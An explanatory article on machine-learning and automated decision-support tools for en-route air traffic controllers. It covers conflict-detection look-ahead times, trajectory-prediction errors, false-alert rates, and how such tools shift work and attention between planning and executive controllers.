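# AI decision support for air traffic controllers: workload, trust, and the division between tactical and strategic control

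## How a sector of airspace is controlled and where AI tools enter

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them through shared airspace in good order. Tower and approach controllers mostly sequence aircraft for take-off and landing. En-route controllers, who work in area control centres, handle flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Most of their work is finding and resolving conflicts, which are predicted cases of two aircraft coming closer together than the rules permit. Software has helped them find conflicts for years. Newer tools, some of them built with machine learning, also recommend what to do, from holding a flight on the ground to turning it ten degrees in the air. Formally, a human still makes the decision. Anyone introducing or evaluating such a tool needs to find out whether that human has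 the time, information and skill to do so in practice.

One controller could not safely watch all of a centre's airspace, so the centre divides it into sectors. According to *The Area Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, the number of sectors depends on the size of the airspace, the amount and complexity of the expected traffic, and bad weather. Two controllers normally run each sector. The executive controller speaks to the pilots, while the planning controller arranges with neighbouring sectors how flights will enter and leave.

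Between them, the controllers must keep aircraft either at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, a requirement called the separation minimum. NATS (2015), the company that runs Britain's en-route control, gives speeds of up to 500 knots. At that speed an aircraft covers 5 nautical miles in 36 seconds, and two aircraft flying head-on close the same distance in 18, so controllers have to start working on a conflict before the aircraft reach the minimum.

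### One flight through a sector

Work on a flight begins hours before take-off with the traffic manager, who balances traffic against capacity across many sectors. A sector's capacity is the number of flights that may enter it in an hour. Martins, Finck and colleagues, in *Feasibility study of Flight Centric Mode of Operations*, list what it depends on, including the pattern of traffic flows, the places where routes are likely to conflict and the chance that aircraft will climb or descend. If forecast traffic exceeds capacity for some hour, the traffic manager can delay flights on the ground, route them around the sector, or keep them at a lower level so that they pass beneath it. The centre can also split the sector and give each part its own pair of controllers, but the added boundaries require more coordination and each pair has less room to move aircraft. Traffic managers do not separate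 aircraft themselves, but their choices largely determine how many an executive controller will handle at once.

SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* illustrates what happens next with an invented flight, IVB995. Before the pilot first contacts the sector, the planning controller receives an estimate for the flight and plans its climb. IVB995 is at flight level 320 (about 32,000 feet) and its crew want 400. Another flight, ABC123, is already cruising at 400 and will leave the sector over the same point, so the planning controller sets 380 as the level at which IVB995 will leave. A third flight, DJK0905, crosses the route at 360, so the planning controller advises the executive controller to let IVB995 climb only to 340 at first.

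Several minutes later the crew call in on the sector's frequency. The executive controller asks them to confirm the flight level they want and clears them to 340. This kind of instruction or permission is called a clearance, and the pilot follows it.

The plan changes when the executive controller sees that IVB995 is climbing fast enough to get above DJK0905 in time. The executive controller discusses this with the planning controller, asks the pilot whether the aircraft can maintain its climb rate, and clears it to 380. The executive controller also notices that the routes diverge after the exit point, and asks the planning controller to request a direct route from the next sector, which agrees. IVB995 turns onto the direct route once it is above DJK0905, and when it is also clear of ABC123 it climbs to 400, the level its crew originally wanted.

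Agreements with the next sector are called coordination. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), which adapts NATS's course for new controllers to test software, describes each agreement as specifying a level and the point where control of the aircraft transfers. Every aircraft needs one agreement to enter the sector and another to leave it. Standing letters of agreement between sectors cover the routine cases, and the planning controller negotiates the exceptions.

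Controllers call the traffic manager's work strategic because it arranges traffic before it reaches a sector, and the executive controller's work tactical because it deals with aircraft already there. The planning controller works between the two. Unlike a captain and co-pilot, neither the planning controller nor the executive controller outranks the other unless local rules provide for it. The executive controller follows the planning controller's plan but may dispute it. They also check each other's work when time allows. SKYbrary rates this cross-checking as a good barrier against hazards but adds that it cannot formally be part of the controllers' duties. Relying on the second controller to catch a bad AI recommendation therefore means relying on an informal habit, which lapses when the planning controller is on the telephone and is impossible when one person does both jobs.

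### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Controllers distinguish between keeping separation, which means that aircraft are at least the minimum distance apart now, and ensuring it, which means that they will stay that way without further instructions. Trainees at NATS learn a method that aims to do both. Carvell and colleagues give the example of two flights, BAW123 and AEU666, that are in conflict. The controller climbs BAW123 to a level 1,000 feet below AEU666. If the radio then fails, or an emergency elsewhere takes all the controller's attention, BAW123 will still level off and pass underneath.

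In the example of IVB995, the clearance to 340 ensures separation because the aircraft will stop 2,000 feet below the crossing traffic. The clearance to 380 takes it through the crossing flight's level and is safe only as long as the aircraft maintains its rate of climb. This gets the crew higher sooner, but the executive controller has to monitor the climb.

Two clearances recommended by software may show the same 5 miles of separation on the screen, even though the controller can forget about one and must check the other again within a couple of minutes. A tool that ranks its proposals by distance flown or fuel burnt, and ignores how much monitoring each will need, can look efficient while leaving the controller with many unfinished tasks to remember.

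### The tools, by how far ahead they look

Traffic managers have flow-prediction software, which compares expected demand with capacity. A recent American example is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) SMART platform, which draws on 200 data streams so that staff can plan hours, days or weeks ahead, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

The planning controller uses medium-term conflict detection. SKYbrary's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)* (2025) describes software that predicts each flight's path, compares the paths, and flags pairs of flights that might come too close, allowing for prediction error. The planning controller can then ignore the conflict as unlikely to occur, remove it by changing the conditions on which a flight enters or leaves the sector, or leave it to the executive controller. The aim is to solve more problems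 during planning so that fewer reach the executive controller as urgent ones. NATS's version, iFACTS, predicts flight paths 18 minutes ahead.

For nearer conflicts, the executive controller may have a tactical conflict tool. SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)* describes it as a tool for finding conflicts inside the sector and checking whether a clearance just given has solved one. It usually works from what the aircraft is currently doing. It can also flag a "critical missed manoeuvre", where two aircraft would lose separation if one of them failed to make a planned manoeuvre.

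Short-term conflict alert is a safety net rather than a planning tool. It sounds when aircraft are about to lose separation.

| Tool | Looks ahead | Main user | Works from | Detects, recommends or acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow prediction | Hours; some tools days or weeks | Traffic manager | Schedules, weather, capacity, staffing | Detects overload; newer tools also recommend changes |
| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to 20 minutes, at some centres 30 | Planning controller | Flight plans and the clearances that controllers enter | Detects; a "what-if" function lets controllers try out their own solutions |
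| Tactical conflict tool | 5 to 8 minutes, at some centres longer | Executive controller | Radar tracks, flight plans or both | Detects; some versions recommend a manoeuvre |
| Short-term conflict alert | 1 to 2 minutes | Executive controller | Radar tracks; some versions add the level that the controller has cleared or the pilot has selected | Detects |

No tool in the table acts, in the sense of sending a clearance to an aircraft.

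### Workload, situation awareness and trust

Taskload is the work that traffic requires of any controller, and workload is the effort a particular controller needs to do it. Suppose a sector holds twelve flights, all cruising on routes that never meet. Each may need only two radio calls, one when it checks in and one when it leaves. If half of them instead climb through the others' levels, the count is still twelve, but taskload rises because the executive controller has conflicts to solve, extra clearances to give and climbs to watch. The effect on workload also depends on experience, since the same climbs may take much less effort for a controller with twenty years in the sector than for one in a first month there. When Martins and colleagues simulated the airspace over Budapest, they asked controllers to rate their own workload every two minutes. A tablet beeped, and the controller had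 thirty seconds to choose a number from 1 (underutilised) to 5 (excessive).

Situation awareness means knowing where the traffic is, what it means and what it will do next. Controllers build it by scanning. SKYbrary puts the usual glance at a second or two per aircraft, and controllers try to leave none unattended for more than a minute. In the busier Budapest runs with conventional sectors, a sector held up to sixteen aircraft, and a full scan of that many takes up to half a minute without interruptions. The executive controller handling IVB995 has all three parts of situation awareness. TheController reads the aircraft's level and rate of climb from its label, understands that it will be above DJK0905 before the routes cross, and expects room for a further climb beyond the exit. A colleague taking over at that moment could read the same label without knowing about the crossing or the room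 to climb.

Trust is a controller's attitude towards a tool, and reliance is what the controller does with its advice. The two can differ, since a controller who is short of time may follow advice that he or she doubts. Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the tool performs in the situation at hand. Some tactical conflict tools use radar tracks alone and assume that each aircraft will hold its speed, which is fair for two aircraft in level cruise. SKYbrary warns that such tools are not reliable for aircraft in a climb or descent, whose speed over the ground may change by more than 100 knots. A controller trusts such a tool too much if he or she takes an empty warning window as proof that a climbing aircraft is safe, and too little if he or she also checks every level pair by hand and so loses the time the tool should have saved. The same article states that an absence of warnings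 assures the controller that no potential conflict exists, which is hard to reconcile with its warning about climbs and descents.

### How much the machines decide today

In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues, from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, wrote that no operational system anywhere automates the controller's decisions. They described the tools in use as showing conflicts and predicted paths. Some versions of the tactical conflict tool also suggest actions, such as a ten-degree right turn for one aircraft, so the team's claim that the tools offer no suggestions is slightly too strong.

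The main claim looks sound, and the projects closest to contradicting it are not yet in operation. Carvell and colleagues name ARGOS, a prototype from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, as the closest to an exception, but note that it runs on heuristics (rules of thumb written into the software) rather than recent AI methods. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* presents it as the next-generation system for the organisation's Maastricht centre. In Europe's SESAR research programme, eight experienced en-route controllers spent three days separating simulated traffic with a tactical conflict tool. They used the tool alone, with advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions, and with advice based on expert judgement. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reported the trial before any results were out.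 Carvell and colleagues also have two agents that issue clearances directly to simulated aircraft, without a human relaying them.

SMART went into limited service on 21 September 2026. It proposes schedule changes, and FAA staff review every proposal, the agency told MeriTalk (*FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*). Traffic managers therefore now receive AI advice, but for executive controllers it is still mostly limited to trials.

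### Too few controllers, more flights

Splitting a busy sector takes two more controllers. A centre that does not have them must limit traffic, which causes delays for airlines and passengers. Much of the interest in decision support comes from this staffing constraint.

The size of the US controller shortage depends on the staffing target. In its plan, the FAA (2026) counted about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April and set the number it needs at 12,563, a gap of roughly 1,500. A month before the plan came out, Reuters' *FAA Proposes Hiring 2,300 Air Traffic Controllers in Budget Request* (2026) had put the gap at about 3,500. In between, the agency lowered its target from 14,633, saying that better staffing models and scheduling tools would let it manage with fewer people (Cooper, 2026, *FAA slashes hiring target*). The change removed more than half of the reported shortage without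 adding any controllers. Many controllers work six-day weeks, and overtime in 2024 came to 2.2 million hours. Recruitment is up, with 2,235 trainees in fiscal year 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*), but a new recruit can need more than two years to certify, and some never do.

Europe has record air traffic, averaging 35,959 flights a day over the summer, according to Euronews' *Europe saw record number of summer flights despite Middle East war* (2026). Traffic peaked at 37,659 flights on 24 July, according to the German news report *Im Flugsommer 2026 folgt Tagesrekord auf Tagesrekord* (2026). Flow-management delay in June totalled 3.09 million minutes according to EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report* (2026), or about three minutes per flight. Staffing causes a large part of the delay, although the figures seldom report it separately. For one week in March,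 EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) attributed 79% of en-route flow delay to a single category that combines control capacity and staffing.

NATS says that its technology lets each controller handle more aircraft, which appeals to centres short of staff. But handling more aircraft may leave controllers no extra time to check the tool's advice. If a tool saves the executive controller ten seconds per flight and the centre then raises the sector's capacity to match, the saved time goes to the additional flights.

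Software may not be the most effective way to reduce delays. *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen* reported that Europe's flow delays fell in the summer of 2026 although traffic grew. In Canada, where the national provider Nav Canada has about 2,100 controllers and wants 170 more, delays from staffing and airspace bottlenecks dropped by 85% in a year. CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026) attributes this to the company rehiring more than 50 retired controllers, paying extra for the busiest shifts, and stopping staff from taking accumulated leave at peak times.

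## Choosing how far ahead the tool predicts

The further ahead a tool predicts, the more time a controller has to act on its advice and the less likely the advice is to be right. Whoever sets up the tool has to make this trade-off separately for each user. The right balance depends on how the tool turns radar data into advice, because an error in the first step carries through to every later step.

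### Predicting each aircraft's path

The tool starts with what the centre knows about a flight: its position and speed from radar, its flight plan, the clearances that controllers have entered and the wind forecast. From these it calculates a trajectory, meaning a path in three dimensions and time. For an aircraft cruising on a straight route this is little more than speed multiplied by time. Climbs and descents need a model of the aircraft. A common choice is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), which EUROCONTROL maintains and which treats a climb as an energy budget. Leaving out a correction for temperature, its equation is:

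rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight × *f*

Here *f* is the share of the spare engine power that goes into gaining height rather than speed.

Controllers and their software usually do not know an aircraft's weight. Suppose an aircraft would climb at 2,000 feet per minute at the weight the software assumes, but is 10% heavier. With the same thrust and drag, it climbs at about 1,820 feet per minute. After five minutes it is about 900 feet lower than predicted, which is nearly the whole vertical separation minimum.

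Software can refine its prediction using radar data as the aircraft climbs. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026) starts with many simulated copies of an aircraft, each of which climbs the way some past flight did. With each new radar return, every six seconds, the software gives more weight to the copies that match and gradually discards the rest. On flights kept out of the training data, this improved the estimated time to the top of the climb by 46% over the best alternative tested, and the time to the bottom of the descent by 65%. The correction can begin only once the aircraft is climbing or descending, so it helps an executive controller with the next few minutes more than it helps a planning controller with a descent that starts in a quarter of an hour.

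To predict that far ahead, a tool can use a model trained beforehand on recorded flights. BADA describes a typical aircraft of each type, whereas a trained model describes how aircraft of that type have flown in a particular airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its model keeps BADA's energy equations, which rule out physically impossible climbs, but replaces BADA's values for speed, thrust and drag with values learned from past traffic over England. In a test on a week of flights from July 2019, the average airspeed error for descending Boeing 737-800s fell from 23.0 to 16.8 knots, and the average error in rate of descent fell from 1,009 to 566 feet per minute. Descents are the hardest phase to predict because airlines and airspace designers have their own procedures for them. Even after this improvement, an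 error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would make the predicted altitude wrong by more than the minimum vertical separation.

A learned predictor can also produce a range of plausible paths instead of one. To evaluate that range, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, ask how often it includes the path the aircraft actually took, and whether the simulated flights vary as much as real ones. The tool will miss conflicts if the range is too narrow, and flag aircraft that would have passed safely if it is too wide. The team do not yet claim that their own predictor has met this standard.

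Any predictor tuned to one way of flying can make more errors when aircraft fly differently. *Analysis of Conflict Detection Performance for Trajectory-Based Descent Operations* (Gaydos, Liao and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation of arrivals near Denver that descended with their engines close to idle to save fuel. The conflict software then in use in the United States, which looked 3 to 20 minutes ahead, raised too many false alerts, and adjusting its parameters did not fix this. The simulation left out errors in wind and weight, so conflicts in real traffic would probably have been harder to predict. A learned predictor would also need new data if the way of flying changed, or if another centre wanted to use it.

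### Finding the conflicts

The tool next compares the trajectories in pairs. For twenty aircraft, there are 190 pairs. The simplest version gives only a yes or no for whether each pair will conflict, regardless of how uncertain the trajectories are.

*Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*, by Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy, describes software that estimates the probability of a conflict instead. It simulates each encounter many times with different winds, aircraft speeds and pilot reaction times, and the probability is the share of runs that end in conflict. The display shows a conflict in red above 90%, in orange from 40% to 90% and in green below that. The team describe these thresholds as assumptions that a centre can change. A centre probably should change them, since a 39% chance of losing separation would appear in green.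 Ten air traffic experts, only two of them controllers, gave the concept an average of 8.2 out of 10.

### From a conflict to a recommendation

A tool that also gives advice has to generate manoeuvres, check how each would affect the rest of the traffic, and pick one. Mallard is a prototype that does all of this every few seconds. It comes from Project Bluebird, the research partnership to which Carvell and colleagues belong. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

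Mallard gives every aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes the plan it would fly if there were no other traffic: climb to the preferred level, follow the route, and descend as late as the exit agreement allows. It then simulates all the plans together for up to an hour ahead. The simulation runs in Project Bluebird's digital twin, a software copy of the airspace that uses the learned predictor described above. Some runs vary the wind or delay the pilots' responses. Another assumes that the radio fails and every aircraft continues on its last clearance for 15 minutes. If two aircraft would lose separation only in the radio-failure run, Mallard still treats them as a conflict. Its plans therefore have to keep aircraft separated even if the radio fails, which means it has more conflicts to solve.

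Mallard deals with the earliest conflict in the simulation first. It classifies the conflict by whether each aircraft is level, climbing or descending, the angle at which they meet, and which is faster. For each class it has a list of manoeuvres, which the developers ranked with advice from controllers. If two aircraft are meeting head-on at the same level, the first choice is to move both to their own left, into lanes parallel to the route. The lanes are 7 nautical miles apart and satellite navigation keeps each aircraft within a mile of its lane, so at least 5 miles remain between them. A lower-ranked option is for one aircraft to descend, or to climb if the lower level is taken.

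Mallard inserts the chosen manoeuvre into the two flight plans, leaves the rest of each plan unchanged, and simulates the whole sector again, because an aircraft that has moved left may now conflict with a third aircraft. It solves any new conflict in the same way. If the sector still has a conflict after three steps, Mallard undoes the latest one and tries the next manoeuvre on the list. An aircraft that has moved left to pass another cannot go back to the right until they have passed, which prevents the search from alternating between two bad solutions. If no manoeuvre works, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller, which Kent and colleagues count as a failure.

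Mallard accepts the first plan that clears the whole sector, even if another would have been shorter, so the order of the list is the only ranking. This saves computing time and makes the advice easy to explain, but for anyone assessing the tool, the list deserves as much scrutiny as the software. Other tools compare candidates. The American arrival tool that Gaydos and colleagues studied tries several changes of speed and route, then shows the controller the one that meets the aircraft's arrival time with the fewest conflicts.

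Once it has a plan, Mallard ties each clearance to a condition instead of a clock time. For example, an aircraft returns to its route when it has passed the aircraft it was avoiding, whether that happens at 14:23 or 14:25. This makes the plan less sensitive to timing errors, although a late aircraft can still come into a new conflict with a third aircraft.

There is little evidence so far that Mallard works. Controllers who went through examples with the developers found its logic familiar, and it has resolved conflicts in a few simplified training scenarios. The full assessment had not yet been done when Kent and colleagues wrote their paper. The design also depends on fixed lanes, so as it stands it would not work where storms force aircraft off their routes.

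### How the error grows

Suppose the tool's estimate of an aircraft's ground speed is wrong by 15 knots, which is plausible given the airspeed errors that Pepper and Keane's team measured in descents. The position error is the speed error multiplied by the time, so the aircraft is 0.5 nautical miles from its predicted position after 2 minutes and 5 nautical miles after 20.

The effect of this 5-mile displacement depends on how the aircraft's paths meet. If one aircraft is following another along the same track, the gap between them shrinks or grows by the full 5 miles. If they cross at right angles at equal speeds, their closest distance changes by about 70% of the displacement, or 3.5 miles. If the tool predicts that a crossing pair will pass 8 miles apart, they could pass 4.5 miles apart, which is below the minimum, while a pair it predicts will pass 2 miles apart could pass 5.5 miles apart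 without any intervention.

One remedy is to require more separation the further ahead the tool predicts. According to Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, ARGOS, the Maastricht centre's prototype for automating routine traffic, must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 at one minute ahead and 8 at eight minutes ahead. The extra distance covers a 15-knot error in one aircraft's speed, which puts its predicted position off by a quarter of a mile after one minute and 2 miles after eight. But if two aircraft on the same track had 15-knot errors in opposite directions, the gap between them would change by 4 miles in eight minutes, more than the 3 extra miles required. The extra mile at one minute is more than speed error alone would need. It may allow for a pilot who is slow to start a turn, but Hendrickx doesn't derive the figures.

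Wider buffers catch more real conflicts but also flag more aircraft that would have passed safely. If the ARGOS requirement kept widening at the rate it does between one and eight minutes, it would exceed 11 nautical miles at 20 minutes, more than double the separation minimum.

However, an early warning means that a much smaller manoeuvre can resolve the conflict. The table assumes an aircraft flying at 450 knots and ignores the time it takes to begin the manoeuvre.

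| Time before the conflict | Displacement from a 15-knot error | Turn needed to move 5 nautical miles sideways | Speed change needed to move 5 nautical miles along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.5 nautical miles | 19° | 150 knots |
| 8 minutes | 2 nautical miles | 5° | 38 knots |
| 20 minutes | 5 nautical miles | 2° | 15 knots |

Cruising jets can vary their speed only a little, so two minutes before a conflict the executive controller has to turn an aircraft or change its level. Twenty minutes before, a speed change of 15 knots would be enough. But a 15-knot error in the predicted speed may be the only reason the tool shows a conflict, in which case the speed change is unnecessary.

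### Why most alerts can be false

A tool can be right about nearly every pair of aircraft and still raise mostly false alerts, because most pairs were never going to conflict. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs will lose separation unless somebody acts, and the tool detects 95% of these conflicts but wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs. It detects 19 conflicts, misses one, and flags 49 of the 980 harmless pairs, so only 19 of its 68 alerts (28%) are real.

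These figures are invented, but they show which one matters most. The next table varies only the share of harmless pairs that the tool flags.

| Harmless pairs flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2% | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 1% | 19 | about 10 | 66% |

Improving detection from 95% to 100%, with false alarms still at 5%, would add one true alert and raise the share of alerts that are true only to 29%. That alert could matter a great deal, because the tool would otherwise have missed the conflict, but the controller would still have 49 false alerts to dismiss. At 20 seconds each, these take about 16 minutes, and they also reduce the controller's trust in the tool.

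A longer look-ahead time tends to move a tool towards the top of the table. As the predictions get worse, the developer can widen the buffers to keep detecting 95% of conflicts and accept more false alerts, or leave the buffers alone and miss more conflicts. A supplier's accuracy figure does not show which has happened. The tool in the first example classifies 950 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, so the supplier could call it 95% accurate, but a tool that never raised an alert would classify 980 correctly.

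The true rates of false alerts and missed conflicts are hard to measure in live traffic. When a controller acts on an alert and the aircraft pass safely, nobody can be sure whether the alert was false or the controller prevented a conflict. Gaydos and colleagues therefore let their simulated aircraft fly on without a controller intervening, which exposed both kinds of error. A centre that wants figures for its own airspace needs a similar test, with separate results for each look-ahead time and for level, climbing and descending aircraft.

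### Which look-ahead time for which user

Traffic managers count flights, so they can use predictions that are too imprecise for separating two aircraft. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (US National Research Council, 1998) described a tool that began planning arrivals 45 minutes before they reached the final approach and displayed the expected load in 15-minute blocks. A 15-knot speed error over 45 minutes displaces an aircraft by about 11 nautical miles, or a minute and a half of flying at 450 knots, so most flights still fall in the right block. When predicting several hours ahead, late departures matter more than speed errors. A flight that leaves 20 minutes late may enter the sector in a different hour from the one the traffic manager planned for.

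Mistakes at this range delay passengers rather than reduce the separation between aircraft. If the traffic manager holds ten flights on the ground for an overload that never comes, those flights are delayed unnecessarily. This is a reason to wait for a more certain forecast where possible, but the manager can't hold a flight at the gate once it has taken off, and so often has to decide while the forecast is still uncertain.

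A look-ahead of about 20 minutes suits planning controllers well because they can wait for a better prediction and still have time to agree a different entry level with the neighbouring sector before the flight arrives. A longer look-ahead can also save work. The National Research Council reported that when controllers at the Indianapolis centre tested URET, a 20-minute conflict tool, in the 1990s, they gave aircraft fewer instructions and no aircraft lost separation. The tool let them see that some aircraft they would otherwise have moved apart as a precaution would pass safely without instructions.

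The Indianapolis result is encouraging, but a third controller operated the tool and advised the usual two. The controllers thought a planning controller could easily operate it without the third, but the test did not establish that. A centre short of staff would have to check this before counting on the benefit.

Predicting much more than 20 minutes ahead is harder to justify. *A Human-Centered Approach to Developing Safe Systems* (Daouk, 2002) described a EUROCONTROL design that would have warned of conflicts 20 to 60 minutes ahead, mainly for the planning controller. Over an hour, a 15-knot speed error becomes a position error of 15 nautical miles. An aircraft flying at 450 knots also covers 450 nautical miles in that time and may cross several sectors, where controllers might change its route or level.

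Executive controllers need the most reliable advice because they have the least time to question it. Their tools usually predict 5 to 8 minutes ahead, which suits the work they can do. When an aircraft is 20 minutes from a conflict, its pilot is often still talking to another sector, so the executive controller cannot instruct it yet. The National Research Council also warned that a planning display could draw the executive controller's eyes away from the radar. Two minutes is too short for a tool that gives advice, because the controller has to read the advice, check it, speak to the pilot and wait for the aircraft to turn.

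A tool can simulate far ahead but wait to show its advice. Mallard checks its plans over an hour but issues each clearance only when the traffic meets the condition attached to it. The software can therefore check for later consequences without filling the screen with doubtful conflicts. The advice may still change every few seconds as new radar data arrive, which would make it hard to work with. Hendrickx lists stable solutions as a requirement for ARGOS.

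When the look-ahead time is too long, the planning controller is likely to notice first. He or she telephones the next sector and agrees a lower level for a flight, and a minute later the predicted conflict disappears. The two controllers must then undo the agreement or leave the aircraft burning extra fuel. When the look-ahead time is too short, the planning controller has no time to solve conflicts and passes them to the executive controller. Turns and level changes then bunch together in the last few minutes before aircraft would meet.

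A centre can check for both faults by recording when each alert first appears, whether it persists, and how much time remains when a controller acts on it. If most alerts that appear 15 to 20 minutes ahead vanish by 10 minutes without anyone acting, the tool is showing them too early. If this happens only with descending aircraft, the centre can shorten the prediction time for descents and keep the longer one for level traffic. If the alerts are sound but controllers still wait until three minutes remain, predicting further ahead will not help, and the centre needs to find out why they wait.

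## Dividing the work between the planning and the executive controller

A prediction tool can show a conflict while one of the aircraft is still in another sector. Someone then has to decide whether the planning controller should resolve it before that aircraft arrives or leave it to the executive controller. If nobody has decided, the controllers may wait. The tool also changes where each controller looks, and therefore how much they can help each other.

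### How the tools change the two jobs

EUROCONTROL wanted to know how controllers' work would change if centres installed medium-term conflict detection, monitoring aids and electronic coordination together. Monitoring aids warn that an aircraft has left its cleared route or level, and remind controllers of actions that are due. Electronic coordination lets planning controllers send proposals to a neighbouring sector on screen instead of telephoning. Dehn, Lowe and Hill (2007), in *First ATC Support Tools Implementation (FASTI)*, went through the planning and executive controllers' jobs step by step and noted what each has to notice, remember and decide with and without the tools. Four current or former controllers, working in pairs, used the tools on a demonstrator and explained what they were doing. Four people are enough to describe how controllers work with the tools, but too few to show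 how often they make mistakes.

A planning controller still looks for conflicts among flights due to enter the sector, then works out how serious each one is, chooses a solution and arranges it. The controller once had to imagine both aircraft moving along their routes, but the screen now shows the paths, the predicted closest distance and the free levels. One participant used the red trail in a side view of the flight's path to judge what to do. A long trail meant a change of level was the likely solution.

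| | Planning controller | Executive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Easier | Finding conflicts, estimating how close the aircraft will come, finding a free level | Noticing that an aircraft has left its cleared level or route, remembering to hand it to the next sector |
| New, or more important than before | Judging whether a prediction is reliable, choosing between a message and a telephone call, keeping track of unanswered requests | Entering every clearance, knowing which deviations the software does not detect |
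| Less needed | Helping to monitor aircraft in the sector | Recalling each clearance to check that the pilot is following it |

Work shifts mainly from the executive to the planning controller, who may not have time for it. When they could, the participants also checked the levels and routes of aircraft that the conflict display had not flagged, so the planning controller repeated part of the tool's search. Dehn and colleagues could not tell whether this came from habit or from doubts about the tool. They warned that planning controllers who react to every conflict as soon as it appears will be busier and more likely to lose their place in a half-finished task.

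If the executive controller clears an aircraft to flight level 340 but forgets to enter the clearance, the software keeps predicting from the old one. It may then show the planning controller a conflict that no longer exists or miss a real one. This mistake is easy to make because the job feels finished once the executive controller has spoken to the pilot, and it is most likely when the sector is busy. Dehn and colleagues suggest that executive controllers make a habit of typing the clearance while they say it.

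Electronic coordination also has drawbacks. A planning controller makes telephone calls one at a time and usually gets an answer before hanging up. With messages, several requests can be open at once, and the planning controller has to remember what each was for. The receiving controller can answer them in any order without being interrupted, but may answer one too late for the reply to be useful. The participants said they would send messages for routine changes of level and direct routes, and telephone when they expected a discussion.

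### The second pair of eyes

Planning controllers also watch the radar for things that the executive controller has missed. Dehn and colleagues expected them to do less of this when they had a conflict display. Monitoring aids partly make up for this, but the ones in the demonstrator did not warn of a change in an aircraft's rate of climb or descent. If IVB995, in the earlier example, had slowed its climb through the other flight's level, the aids would have given no warning, and the planning controller would have been less likely to be watching the radar.

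The FAA tested this shift of attention in a simulation, reported in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002). The participants were 16 certified controllers with an average of 15 years' experience, none of whom had trained on such a tool before. They worked in pairs and took turns as radar controller and data controller, the American names for the executive and planning controllers.

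The pairs worked with one of three sets of equipment. The first was paper flight strips, which carry each flight's details. The second was an electronic list of flights that marked predicted conflicts. The third, full automation, added a map of the conflicts and a function for trying out solutions. Traffic was either light (about 25 aircraft) or heavy (about 35). A supervisor would have been about to remove the second controller in light traffic and to add a third in heavy traffic. Each run lasted 33 to 40 minutes.

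Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10. Shortly afterwards, the radar screen displayed a question, such as which aircraft were not following their clearances. An eye tracker recorded where the data controller looked.

| Comparison | Result | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data controller's gaze, by equipment | More on the radar with paper strips, no clear difference with the conflict list, more on the tool with full automation | 77% |
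| Correct answers about the whole sector, by position | Higher as radar controller than as data controller | 47% |
| Correct answers about the whole sector, by equipment | Lower with more automation | Too weak to pass the study's own threshold |
| Highest workload rating in a run, by equipment | Higher with full automation than with the conflict list; neither differed clearly from paper | 19% |
| How hard controllers said they had worked, by equipment | Higher with full automation than with paper | 19% |
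| Highest workload rating in a run, by traffic | Higher in heavy traffic | 91% |

The last column gives partial eta squared, which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. It follows from the test statistics Willems and Heiney published. For the effect of equipment on the highest workload rating, they report *F* = 3.44 with 2 and 30 degrees of freedom, so partial eta squared is (2 × 3.44) ÷ (2 × 3.44 + 30), or 19%. The percentages do not add to 100% because each one leaves out the variation due to the other factors.

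The tool's strongest effect by far is the change in gaze. Its effect on workload is much smaller, and tiny compared with the effect of traffic. The average workload rating also rose with automation, but the increase was not statistically reliable.

According to the study's abstract, more automation lowered situation awareness, but the evidence is mixed. Controllers tended to answer questions about pairs of aircraft faster with full automation than with the conflict list, and about as fast as with paper. An expert who watched the runs saw no effect of automation on awareness, although he mostly watched the radar controller. Among the six controllers who completed every condition, the radar controllers tended to answer more questions correctly without automation, while the equipment made no difference to the data controllers' accuracy. This could be because automation left the radar controllers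 with less help from the data controllers, but six people are too few to tell.

Willems and Heiney gave the data controllers a new tool but did not change their duties, the first of which was to help the radar controller. In light traffic they had time to plan with the tool and to discuss solutions at length with the next sector. In heavy traffic the radar controller needed them and they used the tool less, which matters for any centre that counts on it to cope with peaks. Willems and Heiney suggest bringing in data controllers about half an hour before a rush to remove conflicts while there is time, then having them go back to helping the radar controllers once it begins.

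Ten of the 16 controllers missed some of the conditions, and Willems and Heiney replaced the missing data with overall averages, so these effect sizes are rough. The controllers were also new to the tool, and some of the extra workload may disappear with practice.

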